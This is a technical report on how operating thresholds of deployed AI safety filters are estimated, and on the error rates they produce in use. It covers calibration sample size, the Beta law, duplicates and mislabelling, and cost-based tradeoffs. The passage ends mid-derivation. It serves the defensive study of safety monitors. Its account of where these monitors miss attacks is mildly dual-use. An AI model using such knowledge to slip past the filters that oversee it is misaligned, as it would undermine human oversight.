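# Instability of operating thresholds in deployed AI safety filters

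## What is an operating threshold, and what does it mean for one to be uncertain?

An AI safety filter is a program that screens what users type to a language model, or what the model writes back, for harmful content. A component called the guard model gives each text a numerical score, and in this report a higher score always means the text is more suspicious. When the score exceeds a set value, called the operating threshold, the filter acts, usually by blocking the text. Guard models include classifiers trained for the purpose, general language models given moderation instructions, and small probes attached to the language model being screened.

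The threshold is a single number that determines both how many legitimate users the filter turns away and how many attacks get past it. Operators usually estimate it from a limited set of example scores, and a different set would have given a different number. A threshold is uncertain when nobody knows exactly what error rates it will produce in use, and those rates may differ noticeably from the ones its operator intended.

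### From score to decision

Take a request to explain how attackers exploited a flaw in the web framework Apache Struts in the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give a request like this as an example of a legitimate prompt that resembles an attack. Their work informed the filters that Google runs on its public Gemini models against cyberattack requests. While Gemini reads the prompt it computes a long list of internal values, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A probe, which is a very small classifier, condenses them into one score:

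s = σ(f(X) + b)

X stands for the activations, f for the trained probe and b for a constant learned in training, while the function σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The filter acts if the score s is greater than the threshold τ. If the Equifax prompt scored 0.62 (an invented figure), the user would get an answer at τ = 0.70 but not at τ = 0.60, even though the prompt and the probe were the same.

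When a filter flags something, it can check it further instead of refusing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a filter built at Anthropic in which a first classifier that uses little compute screens everything and a stronger one examines only what the first has flagged. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra compute but does not by itself cause a refusal, so the first threshold can be loose. In one version, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. The final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic.

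Probes are one source of scores. A purpose-built classifier can also output a probability directly, as in the guard model that Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, built to screen a chatbot's answers sentence by sentence. Many guard models, though, are language models that reply with the word "safe" or "unsafe". For these, as Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, explain, the score comes from the raw values z that the model assigns to the two words before it picks one:

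p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

The remaining option is to ask the language model for a number, such as its confidence from 0 to 100. This is convenient but works badly at the low false-alarm rates that matter. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) compared stated numbers with token probabilities on the model QwQ-32B with its reasoning switched off, setting each threshold so that at most 1% of safe texts raised an alarm. Token probabilities caught 30.6% of unsafe texts on average, while stated numbers caught 10.0%, and none on five of the nine datasets. The two kinds of score ranked texts similarly overall. The researchers attributed the gap to coarseness, since a model that states only a few round numbers leaves few places to put a threshold.

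### The error rates

An invented day of traffic is enough to define the terms. A filter meets 10,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate prompts that the filter flags, here 99 of 9,900, or 1%. If the filter blocks what it flags, each of the 99 is a false block. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful prompts that it flags, here 80%, and the miss rate is the other 20%. The false-positive and true-positive rates together make up the operating point, which moves when the threshold moves.

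Prevalence, the share of harmful prompts in the traffic, is 1% in this example. Neither error rate's definition includes prevalence, but it matters to anyone who reviews the flagged prompts because it affects how many of them are legitimate. Here, 99 of the 179 flagged prompts are legitimate, more than half, even though the filter's false-positive rate is only 1%.

Researchers often summarise a guard model by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one. AUROC depends only on how the model ranks inputs, so the single operating point in the table is consistent with any AUROC from 0.792 to 0.998. The table gives 990,000 pairs of one harmful and one legitimate prompt. In 784,080 of them the filter flagged the harmful prompt and passed the legitimate one, so the harmful prompt must have scored higher. In 1,980 it did the reverse,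 so the harmful prompt must have scored lower. In the rest it flagged both or passed both, so either prompt could have scored higher. Nor does AUROC determine how well a filter performs at a particular threshold. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, and found cases where a detector with a high AUROC caught few attacks of a particular family at a strict threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) similarly distinguishes what information a model's activations contain, which a probe can show, from whether an alarm with a locked threshold meets its risk requirements.

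### Choosing a target and estimating a threshold

Setting a threshold involves two steps that are easy to confuse. The first is choosing a target rate, such as flagging at most 1% of legitimate prompts. The second is finding the value of τ that achieves that rate.

For the second act the standard recipe, in the notation of Tehabsim and colleagues, is

τ_α = Q_(1−α)({s(x) : x ∈ C})

C is the calibration set, a collection of legitimate prompts; α is the target false-positive rate; and Q_(1−α) is the score that a fraction α of the scores in C exceed. With 1,000 calibration prompts and a 1% target, the threshold is the eleventh-highest score, so that ten lie above it. This procedure does not use harmful prompts, so it does not control the miss rate.

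Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic first fixed a target refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then set their classifiers' thresholds to meet it. Kramár and colleagues named no target rate and instead chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates on their validation data. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on legitimate security questions. A given rate of false alarms on security questions like the Equifax one therefore counts one twenty-fifth as much as the same rate on ordinary prompts.

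That ratio and the 0.1% are policy choices, not estimates. People may well object to them, but they have no sampling error, and more data would not make them more accurate. The threshold computed from them does have sampling error, because it depends on which prompts happened to be in the calibration or validation set.

### Three reasons for a miss

Write R(τ) for the share of legitimate prompts that score above τ. It needs a subscript, because the share depends on which prompts one means: R_cal for the population that supplied the calibration set, R_0 for the live traffic on launch day, and R_t for the traffic, passing through the system as it then stands, at some later date. The gap between the realised rate and the target then splits exactly into three parts:

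R_t(τ) − α = [R_cal(τ) − α] + [R_0(τ) − R_cal(τ)] + [R_t(τ) − R_0(τ)]

The first bracket is the error from using a finite calibration sample. A few unusual prompts among the 1,000 shift the threshold, and a larger sample reduces this error.

The second is a mismatch between calibration data and traffic, which a larger sample of the same kind does not fix. In experiments by Tehabsim and colleagues, thresholds set for a 5% false-positive rate on curated instructions produced rates between 11.6% and 27.2% for one detector on real users' prompts, depending on the language model it was attached to. The rate can vary widely even within a single subject. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an earlier Anthropic filter flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in one standard exam set and 26.05% of those in a harder one.

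The third bracket covers change over time. Users find new tasks, attackers adapt, and a company may update the model whose activations its probe reads, which changes the probe's scores even if the prompts stay the same.

The three parts can also cancel, so a filter that runs at its target rate this week may do so because two errors of opposite sign offset each other. The calibration set by itself provides information only about the first part, so an error bar computed from it leaves out the other two.

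### An uncertain number or an uncertain rate

How much a threshold's value varies is a misleading measure of its uncertainty. Two hypothetical filters, each with a 1% target and 1,000 calibration prompts, show why.

For filter A, 99% of legitimate prompts score between 0 and 0.30, and the other 1% score between 0.80 and 1. Any threshold between 0.30 and 0.80 therefore gives a false-positive rate of 1%. If exactly ten calibration prompts fall in the upper group, the eleventh-highest score, which sets the threshold, is at the top of the lower group, near 0.30. If eleven do, it is near 0.82. This one-prompt difference moves the threshold by about half the scale but changes the false-positive rate only from about 1.1% to about 0.9%.

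For filter B, 10% of legitimate prompts score between 0.900 and 0.910, spread evenly across that range, and none score higher. The right threshold is 0.909, which gives a false-positive rate of 1%. Lowering it to 0.908 doubles that rate to 2%. Rounding the threshold to 0.91 reduces the rate to zero, while rounding it to 0.90 raises the rate to 10%.

There is a simple relation behind this. For scores that vary smoothly, the threshold's standard error over repeated calibration samples of size n is roughly

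√(α(1−α)/n) / f(τ)

where f(τ) is the density of legitimate scores at the threshold. Sparse scores make the value unstable and crowded scores make it look firm. Converting that movement back into a false-positive rate means multiplying by f(τ), and the density drops out. So a tight interval around the threshold's value is no comfort, and a wide one is no cause for alarm. What affects users is the spread of the error rates.

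The cancellation holds only for the false-positive rate, because the threshold is set using only the scores of legitimate prompts. If 30% of harmful prompts scored inside the gap in filter A's legitimate scores, raising the threshold from 0.30 to 0.82 would lower the detection rate by at least 30 percentage points while hardly changing the false-positive rate.

Scores from real guard models can be more crowded than filter B's. Na examined a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were zero or one. With a false-positive limit of 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its detection rate. When many inputs share the same score, the false-positive rate moves in jumps, and there may be no threshold that meets the target. Sometimes the ties come only from how scores are recorded. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), a study of memory in AI agents, points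 out that probabilities bunch up against 1, whereas their log-odds, log p(yes) − log p(no), keep the inputs in the same order and near-ties distinct. Even with log-odds, two of the study's three models gave verdicts so close to all-or-nothing that no threshold could be tuned.

### Why calibrated scores do not settle the matter

"Calibration" has a second meaning in this field. Score calibration means making scores match true probabilities, so that about 70% of the prompts scoring 0.7 are harmful. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct predictions, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. If a guard model's predictions in one bin average 95% confidence and 80% of them are correct, the gap for that bin is 15 points.

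One might hope that a filter with well-calibrated scores needs no further work on its threshold. In one situation this is nearly true. If an operator can put a cost on each false block and each missed attack, the best rule is to block whenever the probability of harm exceeds

cost of a false block / (cost of a false block + cost of a miss)

If missing a harmful input is nine times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the filter should block any input whose estimated probability of harm is above 0.1. Calculating this threshold doesn't require a calibration set, but data is still needed to check that the probabilities are accurate on live traffic, including near 0.1.

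Calibrated scores alone do not tell an operator which threshold will meet a target false-positive rate. A calibrated score is the probability that a particular prompt is harmful, while the false-positive rate is the share of legitimate prompts that score above the threshold, which depends on how their scores are distributed. Calibration also depends on the prevalence of harmful prompts, but the false-positive rate does not. Suppose a score of 0.9 is accurate on a benchmark in which half the prompts are harmful. In traffic where 1% are harmful and nothing else differs, a prompt with that score has about an 8% chance of being harmful. The scores are now badly calibrated, but the false-positive rate at any given threshold is unchanged.

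Scores can be well calibrated and still useless. A guard model that gave every prompt the same score, equal to the prevalence of harmful prompts, would be perfectly calibrated but could not separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, found something close to this when predicting whether a small model's answers to questions were correct. When asked to state its confidence, the model gave only 8 distinct values over 10,705 answers. Its calibration error was low, at 0.07, but its AUROC was 0.57, barely above chance, and no threshold could select a set of answers that were 90% correct. A probe on the same model had a higher calibration error, 0.22, but an AUROC of 0.88, and at a suitable threshold it could pass 62.1% of all answers with 95% accuracy. Rescaling the probe's scores cut its calibration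 error to 0.006 but left its AUROC unchanged, because this kind of rescaling keeps the answers in the same order. A threshold rescaled along with the scores would pass the same answers as before.

Calibration may still help a threshold work on new kinds of input. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that adding a calibration objective to a guard model's training kept its confidence threshold more usable on kinds of input missing from the tuning data, such as agents' actions, although the threshold still had to be tuned. The uncalibrated version's confidence was unstable on those inputs.

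Liu and colleagues made the first broad measurement of guard models' calibration, testing nine open models on twelve public benchmarks. Their rule of thumb is that a calibration error above 10% is poor, and every model's average exceeded that. The lowest averages were 14.4% on users' prompts, for WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI, and 11.4% on chatbots' responses, for MD-Judge from Shanghai AI Lab. Several of the models made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence, far more than their accuracy justified. A model can classify well and still be poorly calibrated. On one set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had a high F1 score of 92.8% (F1 combines the share of harmful inputs caught with the share of flagged inputs that are harmful) but a calibration error of 34.9%. The researchers also tried temperature scaling, which divides the raw values z by a constant to soften overconfident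 scores. It improved calibration somewhat on responses, but it cannot change a verdict made at a threshold of 0.5, because the label with the higher score still has the higher score after scaling.

Newer guard models have not closed the gap. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) present LLaDA-Guard, whose score is the difference between a text's log-likelihoods under the labels "safe" and "unsafe". They compared it with twelve other guard models at a common threshold of 0.5, reasoning that operators often do not know the prevalence needed to tune a better one. In the table, ranking quality is the area under the precision-recall curve, which, like AUROC, summarises performance across all thresholds. The last column is derived from the models' accuracy on PHTest, a collection of harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about killing a mosquito. All figures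 are percentages.

| Guard model | Calibration error | Ranking quality | F1 at 0.5 | Harmless PHTest prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.75 | 92.66 | 84.91 | 12.1 |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.91 | 92.73 | 84.83 | 23.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.84 | 94.06 | 82.75 | 19.8 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 16.05 | 71.83 | 35.65 | 2.0 |

LLaDA-Guard has the best calibration of the thirteen, in a test run by its own developers. WildGuard's 10.91% is not comparable with the 14.4% that Liu and colleagues measured, because the benchmarks differ. Qwen3Guard ranks inputs best but does worse at 0.5 than LLaDA-Guard and WildGuard, which suggests that 0.5 is a poor threshold for it. ShieldGemma has the worst calibration of the four but by far the fewest false alarms, because it flags very little text, even when the text is harmful. At the same nominal threshold, false-positive rates ranged from 2% to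 23% on the same harmless prompts. An operator who wanted a 1% rate would have to move all four thresholds, and could not work out how far from the calibration errors in the table.

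## How far can a threshold miss its target because the calibration sample is small?

Suppose an operator sets a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate using 200 legitimate prompts drawn at random from the traffic the filter will screen. If nothing changes afterwards, only sampling error can move the realised rate off target. The central 95% of possible rates still runs from about 0.1% to 2.8%. On a service that receives a million legitimate prompts a day, that range corresponds to roughly 1,200 to 27,500 false blocks a day.

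These figures come from an exact formula, which holds for any guard model however its scores are distributed.

### The exact result

Let the calibration set hold n legitimate prompts, let the threshold be the j-th highest of their scores, and let the filter flag anything that scores higher. Write R for the realised false-positive rate, the share of all legitimate prompts that score above that threshold. If the prompts are independent draws and the scores are continuous, so that no two tie, then

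R ~ Beta(j, n + 1 − j)

The Beta distribution describes a random number between 0 and 1, and its two parameters set where the number tends to fall and how much it varies.

The proof replaces scores with ranks. For each prompt, let u be the share of all legitimate prompts that score higher than it does, so that a prompt with u = 0.03 sits right at the edge of the top 3%. A randomly drawn legitimate prompt has a 3% chance of being in the top 3%, a 40% chance of being in the top 40%, and so on. That makes u uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the scores look like. The prompt with the j-th highest score has the j-th smallest u, and this u is R by definition. So R exceeds a value x exactly when at most j − 1 of the n values of u are x or less. Each value does that independently with probability x, which gives

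P(R > x) = Σ C(n, i) xⁱ (1 − x)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to j − 1

Differentiating with respect to x and changing the sign gives a density proportional to xʲ⁻¹(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ʲ, which is the Beta density.

Statisticians found this result in the 1940s while studying tolerance limits, which are bounds meant to contain a stated share of a population. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, traces it to Wilks in 1941 and Tukey in 1947 and applies it to a spam filter, which poses the same problem as a safety filter. The filter flags a message if it scores above the j-th highest-scoring legitimate email in the calibration set, where j is α(n + 1) rounded down. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the same Beta law for conformal prediction, a family of methods that use it to build guarantees.

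Many guard models produce tied scores, and the Beta distribution then gives only an upper bound on the chance that R exceeds any given value. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) states the result in this form. Ties can therefore make the filter flag less than intended and miss more attacks.

### A 1% target at three sample sizes

The average of R is j/(n + 1). Vovk's rule sets the threshold at the lowest calibration score that keeps this average at or below the target. For a 1% target, the rule gives these results:

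| Calibration prompts | Threshold | Standard deviation of the rate | Central 95% range | Chance that the rate exceeds 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2nd-highest score | 0.70 points | 0.12% to 2.75% | 8.9% |
| 1,000 | 10th-highest score | 0.31 points | 0.48% to 1.70% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 100th-highest score | 0.10 points | 0.81% to 1.20% | practically zero |

With 200 calibration prompts, more than half of operators would get a false-positive rate below the target (the median is 0.84%), but about one in eleven would block legitimate users at more than twice the intended rate. Operators could not tell from the calibration set which group they were in.

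The plain quantile recipe sets the threshold at the next score down, the eleventh-highest of 1,000. Its realised rate averages 11/1,001, or 1.10%. With 10,000 prompts the excess is negligible, but with 200 the recipe uses the third-highest score and the rate averages 1.49%, about one and a half times the target. Using the score one rank higher removes this bias but does little to reduce the scatter.

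Tehabsim and colleagues set their 5% thresholds on only 200 prompts and noted that chance alone would cause some deviation. By the same calculation, the central 95% range for a 5% target is 2.4% to 8.4%. On real users' prompts, one of their detectors produced rates that were all above 11%, too far outside this range for chance alone to explain.

### Why strict targets need so many prompts

The standard deviation of the realised rate is

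SD(R) = √(μ(1 − μ)/(n + 2)), with μ = j/(n + 1)

which is close to √(α(1 − α)/n). For small targets, dividing by α gives a relative error of about 1/√(αn). The quantity αn is the number of calibration prompts that score around or above the threshold, and the precision depends on that number rather than on the size of the whole set. A thousand prompts sounds like plenty, but at a 1% target about 990 of them only establish that they score below the threshold. The ten or so highest-scoring prompts determine where it goes.

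Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, turns this into a planning rule for security classifiers at Cisco:

n ≈ 4/(r²α)

Here r is the acceptable error as a fraction of the target, at roughly 95% confidence. Berlin derives the rule for measuring the rate of a fixed threshold, but it also applies to setting a threshold, because the error there has nearly the same standard deviation.

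| Target rate | Within 50% of target | Within 25% | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,600 prompts | 6,400 | 40,000 |
| 0.1% | 16,000 | 64,000 | 400,000 |
| 0.01% | 160,000 | 640,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Prompts expected above the threshold | 16 | 64 | 400 |

The rule assumes a symmetrical bell curve, which is a rough approximation for 1,600 prompts and a 1% target because only 16 prompts lie above the threshold. The exact range in that case is 0.57% to 1.54%. An operator would need about 64,000 legitimate conversations to land within 25% of Anthropic's target of a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat.

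Tightening the target while keeping the sample at 1,000 prompts has the same effect. A 5% target gives a range of 3.7% to 6.4%. At 0.1%, the threshold is the single highest score, and the realised rate may be anything from a fortieth of the target to almost four times it. With 200 prompts, no threshold taken from the calibration scores can reach a 0.1% target. Even a threshold at the highest score, which flags nothing in the calibration set, will flag 0.5% of legitimate traffic on average.

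Looser targets require fewer calibration examples for the same relative precision, but the number is still large. Marques F. (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, tabulates exact minimum sample sizes from the Beta law. With a 5% target, an operator needs 1,806 examples for a 95% chance that the actual rate falls between 4% and 6%, and 7,278 for the same chance that it falls between 4.5% and 5.5%.

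A threshold can land close to its target on one sample even when this spread is wide. Berlin tested a calibration method on credit-card fraud data, using 59,706 legitimate transactions to set thresholds and another 139,315 to check them. At a target of 0.01%, the rate in the second set was 0.0093%, but only about six calibration transactions lay above that threshold. By the Beta law, other samples of the same size could easily have produced rates from 0.004% to 0.02%. Berlin also tried more refined formulas for assigning a rate to each rank, but they hardly helped. With 50,000 examples and a 0.1% target, the refinement changes the estimate by about 0.6% of its value, while sampling error is about 28%.

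An operator who divides a large calibration set can also end up with small ones. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) point this out in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* for engineering models whose error bounds differ from one region of the data to another. The same applies to a filter with a separate threshold for each language. If 10,000 prompts cover 50 languages equally, each threshold is set from 200 prompts. With a target false-positive rate of 1%, four or five of the languages would probably have a rate above 2%.

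### A threshold that rests on four examples

BioFirewall is a filter for genome-editing plans written by AI agents. In *BioFirewall*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) tested a classifier that scores the proteins in such plans for toxic function, using harmless stand-ins for real toxins. Their test data included 362 benign proteins, so the measured false-positive rate could only move in steps of 1/362, or 0.276 percentage points. No threshold gave exactly 1%. With three benign proteins above the threshold the rate was 0.829%, and with four it was 1.105%. Ali et al. used the threshold that gave 1.105% and reported both rates.

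Four proteins out of 362 are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If all 362 were independent, the true rate at that threshold could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.8%. But the data contain groups of similar proteins, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The classifier caught 72% of the toxin stand-ins at this threshold, with a 95% interval of 43% to 89%.

A variant of the classifier, trained to ignore the overall mix of amino acids, shows how much of such an interval can come from the threshold. Its AUROC was 0.985 (interval 0.973 to 0.993), so there was little doubt about how well it ranked proteins. But its detection rate near 1% false positives was 53.9%, with an interval of 2% to 91%. Ali and colleagues computed this interval by resampling the data and resetting the threshold each time, and they attribute its width to the shortage of benign proteins. They had planned to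 test whether the variant beat a cruder classifier that caught 56.2%, but they could not tell from these data.

### Setting a threshold and measuring its rate

A second sampling error enters when the operator checks the threshold. The false-positive rate measured on a finite test set differs from the realised rate, just as an opinion poll differs from an election. If m is the number of legitimate test prompts, the measured rate varies around the target with a standard deviation of about

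√(α(1 − α)/n + α(1 − α)/m)

The first term comes from setting the threshold and the second from measuring its rate. Marques F. gives the Beta-binomial as the exact distribution of the measured rate.

An experiment with a watermark detector, which also compares a score with a threshold, shows the combined effect. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) reports 20 random splits of the data, each with 200 examples for setting a 5% threshold and 800 for checking it. The measured rates ranged from 2.38% to 8.62%, with a standard deviation of 1.82 points, close to the 1.7 points the formula predicts. Any detector without tied scores would show the same spread. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) uses comparisons of this kind to check code. If the average over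 many splits disagrees with the theory, the implementation probably has a fault.

Gowda (2026), in *MEMSAD*, separates the two errors in a single bound. MEMSAD guards the long-term memory of an AI agent by rejecting new entries that look suspiciously similar to recent queries. Let F be the false-positive rate at the ideal threshold, the one that unlimited calibration data would give. With n calibration entries and m test entries, the bound says that the measured rate differs from F by more than ε with probability at most

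2 exp(−(mε²/2) / (F(1 − F) + ε/3)) + 2 exp(−nε²/8)

Gowda evaluates this for 200 calibration entries, 1,000 test entries, F = 0 and a tolerance ε of one percentage point. The first term, for measurement, comes to less than one in a million. The second, for setting the threshold, comes to 1.995. Since no probability exceeds 1, the bound says nothing at all. (Gowda's paper prints 0.45 and 1.6 for the two terms, which do not follow from the formula, but the total is above 1 either way.)

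The problem is the second term, which does not contain F and so allows as much scatter for a rate near zero as for a rate near 50%, although the scatter near zero is far smaller. Reducing that term to 5% at the same tolerance would take about 295,000 calibration entries. With 200 entries, it reaches 5% only if the tolerance is as large as 38 percentage points.

The Beta law cannot directly replace this bound, because it applies to thresholds taken from a ranked list of scores, and MEMSAD sets its threshold at the average calibration score plus two standard deviations. The false-positive rate of such a threshold depends on the shape of the score distribution. Gowda tried six text encoders, the models that turn entries into the numbers MEMSAD compares. The rule flagged no legitimate entries with five of the encoders, and between 8.6% and 13.8% of them with the sixth.

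In practice, Gowda relies on a direct measurement of the false-positive rate. The detector flagged none of 1,000 legitimate test entries, which gives a 95% interval of 0% to 0.4%. This interval covers only the measurement error, which is enough for a threshold already in place. Before calibration, an operator needs the Beta law to know how far the rate might be from its target. Afterwards, the operator can measure the actual rate on a fresh sample of legitimate prompts, however small the calibration set was. The calibration prompts cannot be used for this check because the threshold was set to flag the intended share of them.

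The fresh sample also has to be large enough. Ali and colleagues note that a filter that flags none of 100 benign examples may still have a false-positive rate of up to 2.95%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% at the same confidence takes 299 benign examples with no flags.

A filter's early results in use are informative for the same reason. Marques F.'s proof implies that if a new filter has flagged k of its first m legitimate prompts, it will flag the next one with probability (j + k)/(n + m + 1). If it flags 5 of the first 100, the expected rate rises from 1% to 2.3% for a threshold set on 200 prompts. The expected rate rises only to 1.04% for a threshold set on 10,000 prompts, and the five flags were most likely bad luck.

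### Repeated prompts and wrong labels

All these calculations assume that the prompts are independent, but real calibration sets often contain fewer independent prompts than their size suggests. In an extreme case reported by Ali and colleagues, BioFirewall refused none of 288 legitimate editing plans. If the plans were independent, its rate of false refusals would be below 1.03% at 95% confidence. But the plans came from three templates, and 280 of them differed only in the name of the gene. Counting three independent cases instead of 288 raises the upper limit to 63.2%.

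Duplicate prompts in the calibration sample can make a threshold miss its target by more. If 1,000 calibration prompts consist of 100 different prompts with ten copies of each, the ten highest scores all belong to one prompt, so the tenth-highest score is the highest of only 100 different prompts. For a 1% target, the central 95% range of the actual rate is then 0.03% to 3.6%, compared with 0.48% to 1.70% for 1,000 different prompts.

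Sampling several prompts from one user causes a milder version of the problem. A security researcher who asks ten questions about exploits may supply half of the top ten scores, and the threshold then depends heavily on whether the sample includes that person. Suppose each user contributes c prompts, and ρ is the correlation between two prompts from the same user in whether they score above a fixed threshold. The variance of the share of prompts above that threshold is then 1 + (c − 1)ρ times what it would be if the prompts were independent. With ten prompts from each of 100 users and a correlation of 0.2, the 1,000 prompts estimate that share about as precisely as 360 independent ones would.

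Researchers can reduce such dependence when they assemble the data. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) used a calibration set of 10,000 opening messages from WildChat conversations, with exact duplicates removed. Taking only the first message prevents one long conversation from counting many times, although the same user may still have started several. But removing duplicates makes the 1% target apply to distinct prompts rather than to requests, because a prompt that many people send appears many times in live traffic and only once in the calibration set.

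Wrong labels can also push the threshold too high. Harmful prompts mislabelled as legitimate tend to have high scores, so they take up some of the top ranks used to set the threshold. Suppose 5 of 1,000 calibration prompts are mislabelled in this way and all five score above the threshold, which is set at the tenth-highest score. That score is then the fifth-highest among the legitimate prompts, and the realised false-positive rate averages 0.5% instead of 1%. The higher threshold flags fewer legitimate prompts but lets more attacks through. The relative scatter also grows, because five legitimate prompts now determine the threshold instead of ten.

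In general, if a share η of the calibration set is harmful and a share t of those harmful prompts scores above the threshold, the realised rate is about

(α − ηt)/(1 − η)

A larger sample with the same proportion of labelling errors does not reduce this bias. Strict targets are again affected most. At a target of 0.1%, one high-scoring mislabelled prompt in every thousand uses up the entire allowance and pushes the threshold above the scores of almost all legitimate traffic.

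Cleaning the data too aggressively causes the opposite error. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* also describes dropping every conversation with a toxicity flag. This removes mislabelled harmful prompts, but it may also remove harmless prompts that look dangerous, which are the legitimate prompts most likely to score high. If the flag wrongly removed one legitimate prompt in 200, and all of those would have scored above the threshold, a filter set to block 1% of legitimate prompts would block about 1.5% in use.

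## How does moving the threshold trade false blocks against missed attacks?

Lowering a threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate users, and raising it does the opposite. With the guard model fixed, moving the threshold cannot reduce both false blocks and missed attacks, so whoever sets it also decides, knowingly or not, how many false blocks to accept for each attack stopped. Sampling error then changes that ratio without anyone intending it.

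### The cost rule

The cost rule introduced with calibrated scores comes from comparing two expected costs. Let p be the probability that a prompt is harmful, C_F the cost of a false block and C_M the cost of a missed attack. Blocking costs (1 − p)C_F on average and answering costs p·C_M, so blocking is cheaper when

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a more general form of the rule in which each cost is a difference. C_F is the cost of blocking a legitimate prompt minus the cost of answering it, and C_M is the cost of answering a harmful prompt minus the cost of blocking it. If a filter sends flagged prompts to a weaker model instead of refusing them, C_F is only the gap in quality between the two models' answers, which is a reason to flag more prompts. C_M is likewise only the harm that the attacker could not have done with the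 weaker model or some other tool.

The harm from each kind of error can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's example, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment, loses $20 by refusing an honest one, earns 2% on honest payments it approves and loses the whole sum on fraudulent ones. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above 15.5%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above 3.8%. Similarly, a safety filter should be stricter about pathogens than about lock-picking, because a missed attack could do more harm.

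### The same rule for scores

A guard model's score is rarely the probability of harm in live traffic. What the score does carry is a likelihood ratio, L(s), which is how much more often harmful prompts receive the score s than legitimate ones do. With π for prevalence, Bayes' theorem gives

p / (1 − p) = [π / (1 − π)] × L(s)

and substituting this into the cost rule gives the condition for blocking:

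L(s) > [(1 − π) / π] × [C_F / C_M]

At a prevalence of 0.1%, the first factor is 999. If the two errors are equally bad, a score has to be 999 times as common among harmful prompts as among benign ones before blocking is the better choice. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false block, the score only has to be about ten times as common.

Prevalence and costs affect the threshold only through the ratio πC_M / (1 − π)C_F, as Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) point out for this kind of problem. When attacks are rare, overestimating prevalence tenfold therefore distorts the threshold as much as overestimating the cost of a miss tenfold. Prevalence is also hard to measure, because missed attacks look like legitimate traffic in the filter's logs.

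If a model learned its scores on data that was half harmful and live prevalence is 0.1%, an operator who wants to block at a 10% chance of harm needs a threshold of 0.991, not 0.1. Weights on error rates can also mislead. Kramár and colleagues gave the rate of ordinary false alarms a weight of 50 and the rate of missed attacks a weight of 5. At 0.1% prevalence, there are 999 legitimate prompts for every harmful one. Setting aside their separate weight for security questions, the weights therefore treat one missed attack as about 100 times as bad as one false block, even though the weight on false alarms is ten times larger.

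A simple model shows how much depends on the ratio. Scores for legitimate requests are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and scores for harmful requests are normally distributed with mean 2.5 and the same standard deviation. The AUROC is 0.96, high enough that most people would call the guard model good. The likelihood ratio of harmful to legitimate at score s is L(s) = exp(2.5s − 3.125). At 0.1% prevalence, a million requests contain 1,000 attacks.

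| A miss costs as much as | Best threshold | False-positive rate | Detection | False blocks per million | Missed attacks per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false block | 4.01 | 0.003% | 7% | 30 | 935 |
| 10 false blocks | 3.09 | 0.10% | 28% | 990 | 723 |
| 100 false blocks | 2.17 | 1.5% | 63% | 15,000 | 371 |
| 1,000 false blocks | 1.25 | 10.6% | 89% | 106,000 | 106 |
| 10,000 false blocks | 0.33 | 37% | 98.5% | 371,000 | 15 |

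### A false-positive budget instead

Most of the operators and researchers in the preceding sections started from a target false-positive rate instead of costs. The filter should then catch as many attacks as possible without exceeding that rate.

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that the best rule for this problem is again a cut-off on the likelihood ratio. Take the rule that blocks when L(s) > λ, and compare it with any other rule. Wherever the first rule blocks and the other does not, harmful prompts are more than λ times as dense as legitimate ones. Wherever only the other blocks, they are at most λ times as dense. Adding up over all scores gives

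TPR − TPR′ ≥ λ(FPR − FPR′)

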